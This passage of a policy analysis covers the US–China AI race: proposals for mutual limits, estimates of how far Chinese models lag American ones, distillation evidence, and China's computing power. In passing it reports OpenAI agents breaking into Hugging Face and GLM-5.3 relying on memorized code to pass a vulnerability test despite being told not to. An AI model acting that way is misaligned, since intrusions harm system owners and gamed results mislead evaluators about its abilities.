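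Others accept the danger but think the race is real. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) of the Hoover Institution sees two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and one between the superpowers, and little sign of an arms-control agreement. Rendall and colleagues see a real risk that China will begin racing because Americans insist that it already is.

### Proposals for mutual limits

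On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

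The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) calls their wording careful and slightly vague. They say that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what seems safest for itself and all end up worse off.

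The letter's signatories therefore treat the pressure between countries as real, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race with China is largely an American invention. This difference affects how much the United States needs Beijing's cooperation. If the main race is between American companies, Congress could slow most of it with a domestic law. If Chinese developers would use the pause to catch up, the law could last only a short time without an agreement with Beijing.

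Other proposals range from joint safety research to a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had collected over 50,000 signatures for a ban by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on capability would last, because better algorithms will eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware. They think shared safety research has a better chance, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

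Stronger limits would require each side to check what the other was doing. Verification by inspectors would reduce the need to guess at Beijing's intentions, which an agreement would otherwise depend on completely.

### What each position implies for chip exports

People who accept the diffusion argument can reach different conclusions about chip controls. Chan would keep the restrictions on cutting-edge chips, chipmaking equipment and sales to the Chinese military. He thinks the controls slow China in the near term but speed up its chip industry in the long term, so he wants most of Washington's effort to go into American electricity supply, open-weight models and computing for university researchers. Someone else could decide that the frontier gap matters too little to stop Nvidia from selling China more chips.

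The argument can also support wider controls. If what matters is how many Chinese factories and offices use AI, then the older chips that run finished models matter more than Huang admits, and Washington should restrict those too. Restricting them would probably achieve little in factories, because small models can run on chips that China already makes. Chan's answer seems the most sensible of the three, because it would do limited harm if he is wrong about what Beijing wants.

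Supporters of mutual limits also disagree about chips. Some see the controls as part of the problem. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. If so, loosening the controls might help start negotiations. But Washington can also offer to loosen the controls in return for limits, and it would lose that bargaining chip if it allowed the sales first. Amodei, who signed the letter, still wants the controls tightened.

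Joint safety research, the option that Rendall and colleagues think most likely to work, wouldn't require any change to the chip rules.

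## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. This is the best-documented official estimate of the lag. Other estimates from the same year go as low as four months, and Stanford University put the gap at 2.7 percent. These figures can all be accurate because they compare different models on different tasks.

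### From test scores to months

CAISI starts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. It ran V4 on nine, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Most were public, so developers could have trained on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Two were harder to prepare for: a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private, and CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. However, outsiders can't check private tests for mistakes.

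Averaging the percentages would be misleading, because some tasks are much harder than others. CAISI instead uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. CAISI treats each model as a student with capability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

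p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models, giving each of the five fields equal weight. This puts all the models on a common scale, including older ones that took only some of the same tests.

CAISI then converts θ into points, much like chess ratings. In the V4 evaluation, an extra 200 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by three. The method appendix and charts in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) use the same formula but describe 400 points as multiplying the odds by ten. The two descriptions agree because, on that scale, 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which CAISI rounds to three.

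V4 scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 200-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) by 3.16. So on a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. On a harder task that V4 solves 10 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 26 percent of the time.

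To convert points to months, CAISI plots each country's record-setting models by release date and draws a straight line through each country's points. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. It depends on how fast American models are improving. A 400-point gap is an eight-month lag if American models gain 50 points a month, but a four-month lag if they gain 100. In *On Kimi K3* (July 2026), thezvi made a similar point about Moonshot's new model. He thought it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now."

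The statistical error in CAISI's figure is small. V4 was at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher. American models had been gaining almost 60 points a month, so the 28-point margin of error on V4's score amounts to about two weeks. The choice of benchmarks matters much more. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on a high-school mathematics test, 97 percent to 92, but solved only 32 percent of a set of hacking challenges, against 46 percent for Opus 4.6. CAISI gives all five fields equal weight, so an official worried only about hacking would need a different figure.

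### What CAISI has found since 2025

In its first evaluation, published in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* quotes the main result, that the best American model solved 20 to 80 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. These percentages are relative. On one software benchmark, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4 solved 66.7 percent of the tasks and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 54.8 percent, so Opus 4 solved 22 percent more tasks with a lead of 12 percentage points. The American and DeepSeek models scored almost the same on science questions. Commerce Secretary Lutnick nevertheless said the report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind".

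Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That description fits one hacking benchmark, on which both models scored 40 percent, but on another Kimi scored 50.5 percent and DeepSeek 36.7 percent. Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but trailed it on hacking and software tasks. CAISI did not say how many months Kimi was behind American models.

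In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was eight months behind American models. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found a larger gap because it added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, and V4 did much worse on several of them. For instance, it solved 46 percent of the ARC puzzles, against 79 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

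In July, CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of about four months. Zhipu had claimed that GLM-5.2 coded at a level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it solved 42 percent of PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months in the spring to six in the summer, probably in part because CAISI changed its tests. The July calculation used 15 benchmarks and no longer included the ARC puzzles, on which V4 had done badly. GLM-5.2's better hacking scores must explain some of the drop too. Outside hacking, its scores were almost the same as V4's. It was slightly ahead on science questions and slightly behind on PortBench, and most of the differences were within the margin of error.

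CAISI's next evaluation, with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. In the first, ExploitBench, Kimi K3 received 41 known flaws from part of the Chrome browser and tried to turn each into a working attack. It scored 32 percent for partial progress, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best American models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

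The second test was to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it. The result therefore shows that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks, but not that it could break into a well-run bank. The institutes placed Kimi K3 on their trend chart using ExploitBench alone, with a wide margin of error, and did not convert the result into a lag in months.

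### Why other estimates give different numbers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Like CAISI, Epoch combines many benchmarks into one scale. The two organisations use different sets of scores, so it's reassuring that their estimates are within a month or two of each other, but both rely heavily on public benchmarks and could share the same errors.

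Germany's The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the gap widening, with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that shows a fairly constant gap. Lutnick's comment shows that CAISI's department wanted good news about American models. But two months later CAISI put GLM-5.2 only six months behind American models, which is hard to explain as an attempt to make China look weak.

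AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a smaller lag. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and V4 performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which in mid-2026 was nearly the same as comparing China with the United States because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. They will be a worse measure of China's lag if the best Chinese models become closed.

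The gap was also larger on AISI's simulated network, a long task, than on short tasks that test a single skill. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that GLM-5.2 got about as far through the network as Opus 4.5, an American model almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the strongest American hacking model even when it came out. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, takes the larger gap as a sign that open-weight models are less able to apply what they learned to unfamiliar problems. Small weaknesses also matter more on long tasks, since a model that succeeds at each of 20 steps 95 percent of the time will finish all 20 only about a third of the time.

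Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent, from its annual AI Index, is the gap in March 2026 on a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best models then had ratings of around 1,500, so the gap was about 40 points, which means people preferred the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure itself means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the gap to 1.6 percent without changing the predicted votes. People voting on ordinary answers also can't easily tell which model is better at breaking into a network.

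| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and American models on many benchmarks since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Stanford, March 2026 | Top Chinese and American models by users' votes | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the American frontier in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models of similar ability | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
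| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |

Testers' settings can change the scores too. CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. Thezvi notes that Moonshot reported all of Kimi K3's scores at maximum effort, which usually means letting the model write far more than American models do in similar tests. CAISI turned off the outer safeguards on American models when it measured their hacking skills, because refusals would have hidden what they could do, so an ordinary customer would get less help with hacking from those models than the scores suggest.

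### Unreleased models and tuning to tests

All these estimates use release dates, so they leave out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* puts this time at months for OpenAI and Anthropic but probably days for Zhipu, and concludes that the American companies very likely have much better unreleased models than Zhipu or Moonshot does. If an American lab finished a model three months before releasing it and a Chinese lab released its own at once, a five-month gap between the releases would mean an eight-month gap between the dates the models were finished.

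Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, and CAISI will find closed models harder to test. It evaluated GLM-5.2 and V4 by downloading their weights and running them on servers it rented. To test a closed Chinese model, it would have to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read the private tests and perhaps change which model answered them. CAISI may therefore come to know least about the strongest Chinese models.

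A developer can also train a model to score well on popular benchmarks without making it equally useful for real work. Zhipu and DeepSeek both reported results closer to the American frontier than CAISI found. A company can do this without cheating, by choosing to report the tests on which its model did best. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi treats the benchmarks as an upper limit on how good that model is. He would accept a lag of four to seven months only if he ignored the model's weaker generalisation, its missing features and the American models in the restricted Mythos class.

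Even private tests can include material that a model saw in training. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined. Comparing a program with a memorized version is much easier than finding a flaw in a program the model has never seen. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so correcting for it would lower both countries' scores and might not change the lag much.

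### What the distillation evidence shows

Distillation is the hardest of these problems to correct for. American developers have published the most specific evidence of it. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed 16 million suspicious exchanges, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told the House select committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions by sending requests through third parties.

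The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI gave such accusations the government's official backing. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee drew on it in a joint report in November, writing that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. The White House science director had gone further in July, saying that Moonshot "may have operated a covert platform" for large-scale distillation, according to the committees' chairmen in a House Homeland Security Committee press release.

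All this is strong evidence that distillation happens, but weak evidence of how much it helps. Millions of exchanges might teach a model to plan long tasks, or they might mostly teach it to copy the style of another model's answers. The number of exchanges Anthropic counted for each firm doesn't track the ability of the firm's models very well. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges, but the Chinese models that CAISI had found strongest came from Moonshot and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek accounted for under 1 percent. The firms could also have used other American models, or accounts that Anthropic missed.

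In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House argued that distilled models don't match the originals but can appear to on selected benchmarks. This fits CAISI's results for V4, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results at building attacks. But *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, from the security blog dualuse, gives a counterexample. Zhipu allegedly distilled GLM-5.1 from Opus 4.6, yet GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 on the blogger's private test, which included a flaw that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. One blogger's private test is limited evidence, but it shows that a distilled model isn't always weaker than the original.

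GLM-5.3 shows why outsiders can't separate distillation from a laboratory's own work. The model card *GLM-5.3* states that Zhipu used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made every improvement in post-training, and that hacking ability grew faster than expected as it scaled up this stage. A developer would use an American model's answers in post-training, but it would also run its own reinforcement learning there, and the released weights look the same either way. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House report describes a third possible source of improvement, American data-labelling companies that sell training data to Chinese developers.

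Whether a Chinese model's skills were copied from American models doesn't affect how dangerous it is today, since copied skills work as well as original ones. But it matters a great deal for predicting how far behind Chinese models will be in the future. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind and American companies manage to stop distillation. The lag should grow if the laboratory had been learning mainly from American models, but it would barely change if the laboratory had been using them to save money on work it could do itself. The public evidence is consistent with both possibilities. Policymakers who treat the current lag as a measure of China's independent ability are assuming that Chinese laboratories could do the work themselves.

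### The House committees' claim about cybersecurity

The November report came from a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees concluded in its foreword that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to "remain safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. In April 2025, the select committee had already put the American lead at only about three months, according to HS Today's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.

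The committees' main evidence is a test of GLM-5.3 by an American developer they don't name. The committees say GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The description fits a test by Anthropic. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the lag on this test was clearly below six months.

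But that result comes from one benchmark, which covers flaws in one piece of software, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about free Chinese models. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 had done this in any of them, so this was a real advance, but from a very low level.

Irregular's test of complete operations points to a longer lag. GLM-5.3 finished three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that leading closed models had completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. The scenarios differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. Irregular had first seen similar progress in closed models with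 GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

The committees also cite a finding by CAISI's parent agency that GLM-5.3 is the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. CAISI made a similar finding about GLM-5.2 in July, but also found it well behind the best American models. The GLM-5.3 finding compares it only with other open-weight models, so it doesn't show how close GLM-5.3 is to closed ones.

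So the committees are right about building attacks from known flaws, but their claim is too broad if it covers whole operations. Even before GLM-5.3 appeared, AISI's range of four to seven months made six months a poor safety margin in hacking. The committees' evidence for other "critical areas" is thinner. The report's classified annex may contain more, but the public can't judge it. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls the report "a bit handwavy" about the risks of using Chinese models, because the committees warn of problems that ordinary tests might miss, and any AI system could have such problems.

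### Whether the lag is the right thing to measure

In the committees' most alarming example, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, according to public reports that the committees cite. CAISI had found in May that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind American ones, so if the reports are right, a model well behind the frontier was good enough for these attacks.

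Many security researchers therefore care more about what a model can do than about how it compares with the best. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that cheap open-weight models were making advanced hacking available to more people. Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from the full model would cost a few thousand dollars, and nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

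Businesses also tend to consider whether a model is good enough for its price. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token (a fragment of text) than Chinese ones, and that in August 60 percent of American requests on the service OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. CAISI found a much smaller price difference when it compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of similar ability. Across seven benchmarks, V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. V4 was also slightly more capable, with 800 points to 749, so a customer choosing between inexpensive models would have seen no American lead.

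The lag still matters alongside absolute capability, because the months between an American model gaining a dangerous skill and an open-weight model matching it give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Four months may be enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but probably not old equipment in a hospital or power station. Defenders can use open-weight models too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help.

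The lag matters more in a contest between governments, where each side's attackers face the other's defenders. Even there, the lag in the relevant skill is more useful to know than the overall figure of eight months. Amodei's case for chip controls depends on keeping a long lead over the Chinese state, and AISI's and CAISI's results suggest that the lead in hacking is shorter than the overall figure. For crime and accidents, controls could at best delay when anyone can download a model with a given skill. An official deciding on a chip licence would need to know how long that delay is likely to be, but none of these estimates measures it.

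## How much computing power Chinese developers have

Export controls limit access to compute, so their effect depends on how much Chinese developers already have. By public estimates, they had the equivalent of about 3 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2026, though the true figure could have been under 2 million or around 5 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from chips smuggled into China and chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

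### Counting in H100s

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, adds up four sources:

Compute available to Chinese developers = legal imports + Chinese-made chips + diverted chips + chips rented abroad

Since these chips differ greatly in power, the article converts them all to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 under US rules, so Huawei's Ascend 950DT, with a TPP of 8,000, counts as about half an H100.

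The H100-equivalent (H100e) leaves out memory speed. When running a finished model, a chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory to produce an answer, so faster memory can matter more than faster arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for running models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as just 224,000 H100e. The unit therefore understates how many users Chinese companies can serve.

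Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. ChinaTalk puts them at 460,000 H100e, with 90 percent confidence that the true figure is between 395,000 and 570,000. Much of the uncertainty concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before October 2022, so analysts have to guess China's share. This is less of a problem for later chips such as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China.

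Legal imports could be the hardest part of China's computing power to estimate in 2026 because of the H200. BIS had approved about 880,000 H200-class chips by May, but few had reached China by July. If all of them arrived, China's legal imports would almost triple. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that the January rule would allow around a million of these chips.

### Chinese-made chips

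In June 2025, Kessler told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). He also warned against "a false sense of security" (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 that year, four times his ceiling.

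Foreign parts probably explain most of the difference. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei bought logic dies from TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, through two little-known Chinese companies acting as proxies. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reported that sources inside the US government put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 chips, while analysts who included the TSMC dies projected 700,000 or more. Kessler's figure may therefore have been a fair estimate of what Chinese factories could make on their own, but it was a poor estimate of how many chips Huawei could deliver.

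Outsiders don't know how many of those dies Huawei has left. UDN's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a July 2026 hearing where Representative Young Kim cited a TechInsights figure of about 3 million AI chips that Huawei obtained from TSMC in 2024. If those chips are single dies, they would be enough for at most 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, which use two dies each.

For 2026, Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, the same number that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expects to ship. Epoch reached its figure by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source:

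| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, just before the United States restricted it. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of these stacks and will use up the last of them this year. Smuggled memory is even harder to estimate. Epoch took the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the result highly speculative.

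Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, is usable. Epoch expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make about a million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

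Analysts also have to guess the yield, the share of logic dies that work. If defects are spread evenly over a silicon wafer, yield falls exponentially with the size of the die:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area of the die)

In an example from Epoch, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 percent, while a die of 800 square millimetres with the same defect rate would have a yield of only 12 percent. By the same formula, the dies in the 910C, at about 665 square millimetres, would have a yield of 18 percent, and the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer 950 would have a yield of 35 percent. This difference shows why Huawei made its dies smaller. SMIC's real yields are secret, so two analysts who agree on the number of wafers can easily differ by a factor of two on the number of chips.

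The 950's smaller dies make it a weaker chip than the 910C, at least when measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). A 950 counts as only 0.5 H100e and a 910C as about 0.77, so Huawei's compute output is growing more slowly than its chip count. Epoch estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips are worth 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100e. On these estimates, Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much compute.

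Even that probably overstates Huawei's position, because its software is less mature and uses each chip less efficiently. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers couldn't get a training run to finish.

ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese-made chips total 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for over three quarters of the total, and Alibaba's chip unit comes next with about 70,000. These figures include Huawei chips with foreign dies or memory, so they overstate what China could make if it lost access to both.

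### Diverted chips

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 percent.

CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold, using journalists' reports from the market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) follows CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Both models draw values at random from such ranges thousands of times and report the range of results. That range is wide because nobody knows whether a typical seller sells a few hundred chips or several thousand.

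Epoch also estimated smuggling by adding up the chips that, according to indictments and news reports, left legal supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 percent of that. Epoch reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators and journalists detect. Its median for that share is about 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent, a range that alone makes the highest estimate eight times the lowest.

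Combining the two methods, Epoch reaches a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's median is 452,000 H100e. The two estimates are closer on the number of chips than on total computing power, because Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count as roughly 2.5 H100s each.

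The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch and ChinaTalk both built on CNAS's work and all three rely on much of the same reporting. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro case became public.

Evidence since then suggests that smuggling continues on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 analysis that found trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) counted diverted chips in six months of government records and said its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume".

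### Chips rented abroad

In April, ChinaTalk estimated rented compute at 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigned a plausible size to each known project, mostly in Southeast Asia, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects. It also asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, but none would say.

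In April, ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of China's compute was rented. In November, its *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put the share at two fifths, and about a week later its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put it at roughly a fifth. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at nearly a quarter, according to the Hindustan Times.

The share fell in the new model even though the estimate of rented compute rose to 1.2 million H100e. If that is a fifth of the total, Chinese developers had about 6 million H100e in November, twice as much as the earlier estimates suggest. New chips explain part of this increase, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to add less than 0.9 million H100e in all of 2026. The new model probably also includes compute that the old one left out.

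The newer figures also cast doubt on the April estimate of rented compute. According to ChinaTalk's count of Epoch's data, sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. Subtracting that from 1.2 million leaves about 500,000 at the start of the year, roughly half of the April median. Some of the growth may have come before April, which would narrow the gap.

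Rented chips matter more for training than their share of China's total compute suggests. The April article doubted that Chinese developers could use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. That objection is weak, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building. The November article instead estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, because they are larger than most clusters of Chinese-made chips. It calculates that each tenth of this rented compute that the new remote-access rule stops would set back China's compute for such training by just over a month by the end of 2028.

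### Adding up the estimates

The table uses ChinaTalk's April figures for three of the sources and Epoch AI's for diverted chips. The figures are in thousands of H100e and describe roughly the start of 2026.

| Source | Low | Central | High | Share of the total spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395 | 460 | 570 | 5% |
| Chinese-made chips | 560 | 904 | 1,100 | 17% |
| Diverted chips | 290 | 660 | 1,600 | 41% |
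| Chips rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 | 37% |
| Total | 1,845 | 3,050 | 5,070 | 100% |

Diverted and rented chips together account for more than three quarters of the spread. Diverted chips matter most if the true total is high, because their number could exceed the central estimate by almost a million. Better information about Huawei's factories would reduce the spread by at most a sixth.

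Adding all the low values and all the high ones exaggerates the uncertainty, since the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of 2.4 to 4.3 million. The table may also count some chips twice. A chip missing from a Malaysian data centre could be in China, or still in Malaysia and rented to a Chinese company. The total is therefore somewhat more certain than the split between diverted and rented chips.

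The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from the compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Its independent estimate of 2.8 million H100e is almost the same as the first part's. But it assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any given moment, and gives a plausible range of 10 to 30 percent. The total would be about 5.6 million at 10 percent and about 1.9 million at 30 percent, so the match with the first part could easily be luck.

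A reader of the first article mentioned a Chinese government speech that puts the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure counts operations on 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million total from ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China. If it counts operations on 8-bit numbers, it equals only about 0.8 million H100e.

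Estimates of China's share of the world's compute differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk says they had access to more than an eighth. Epoch's figure covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to about 6 percent of its world total of 20 million H100 equivalents, so the two sources nearly agree on the chips they both count.

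### DeepSeek's chips

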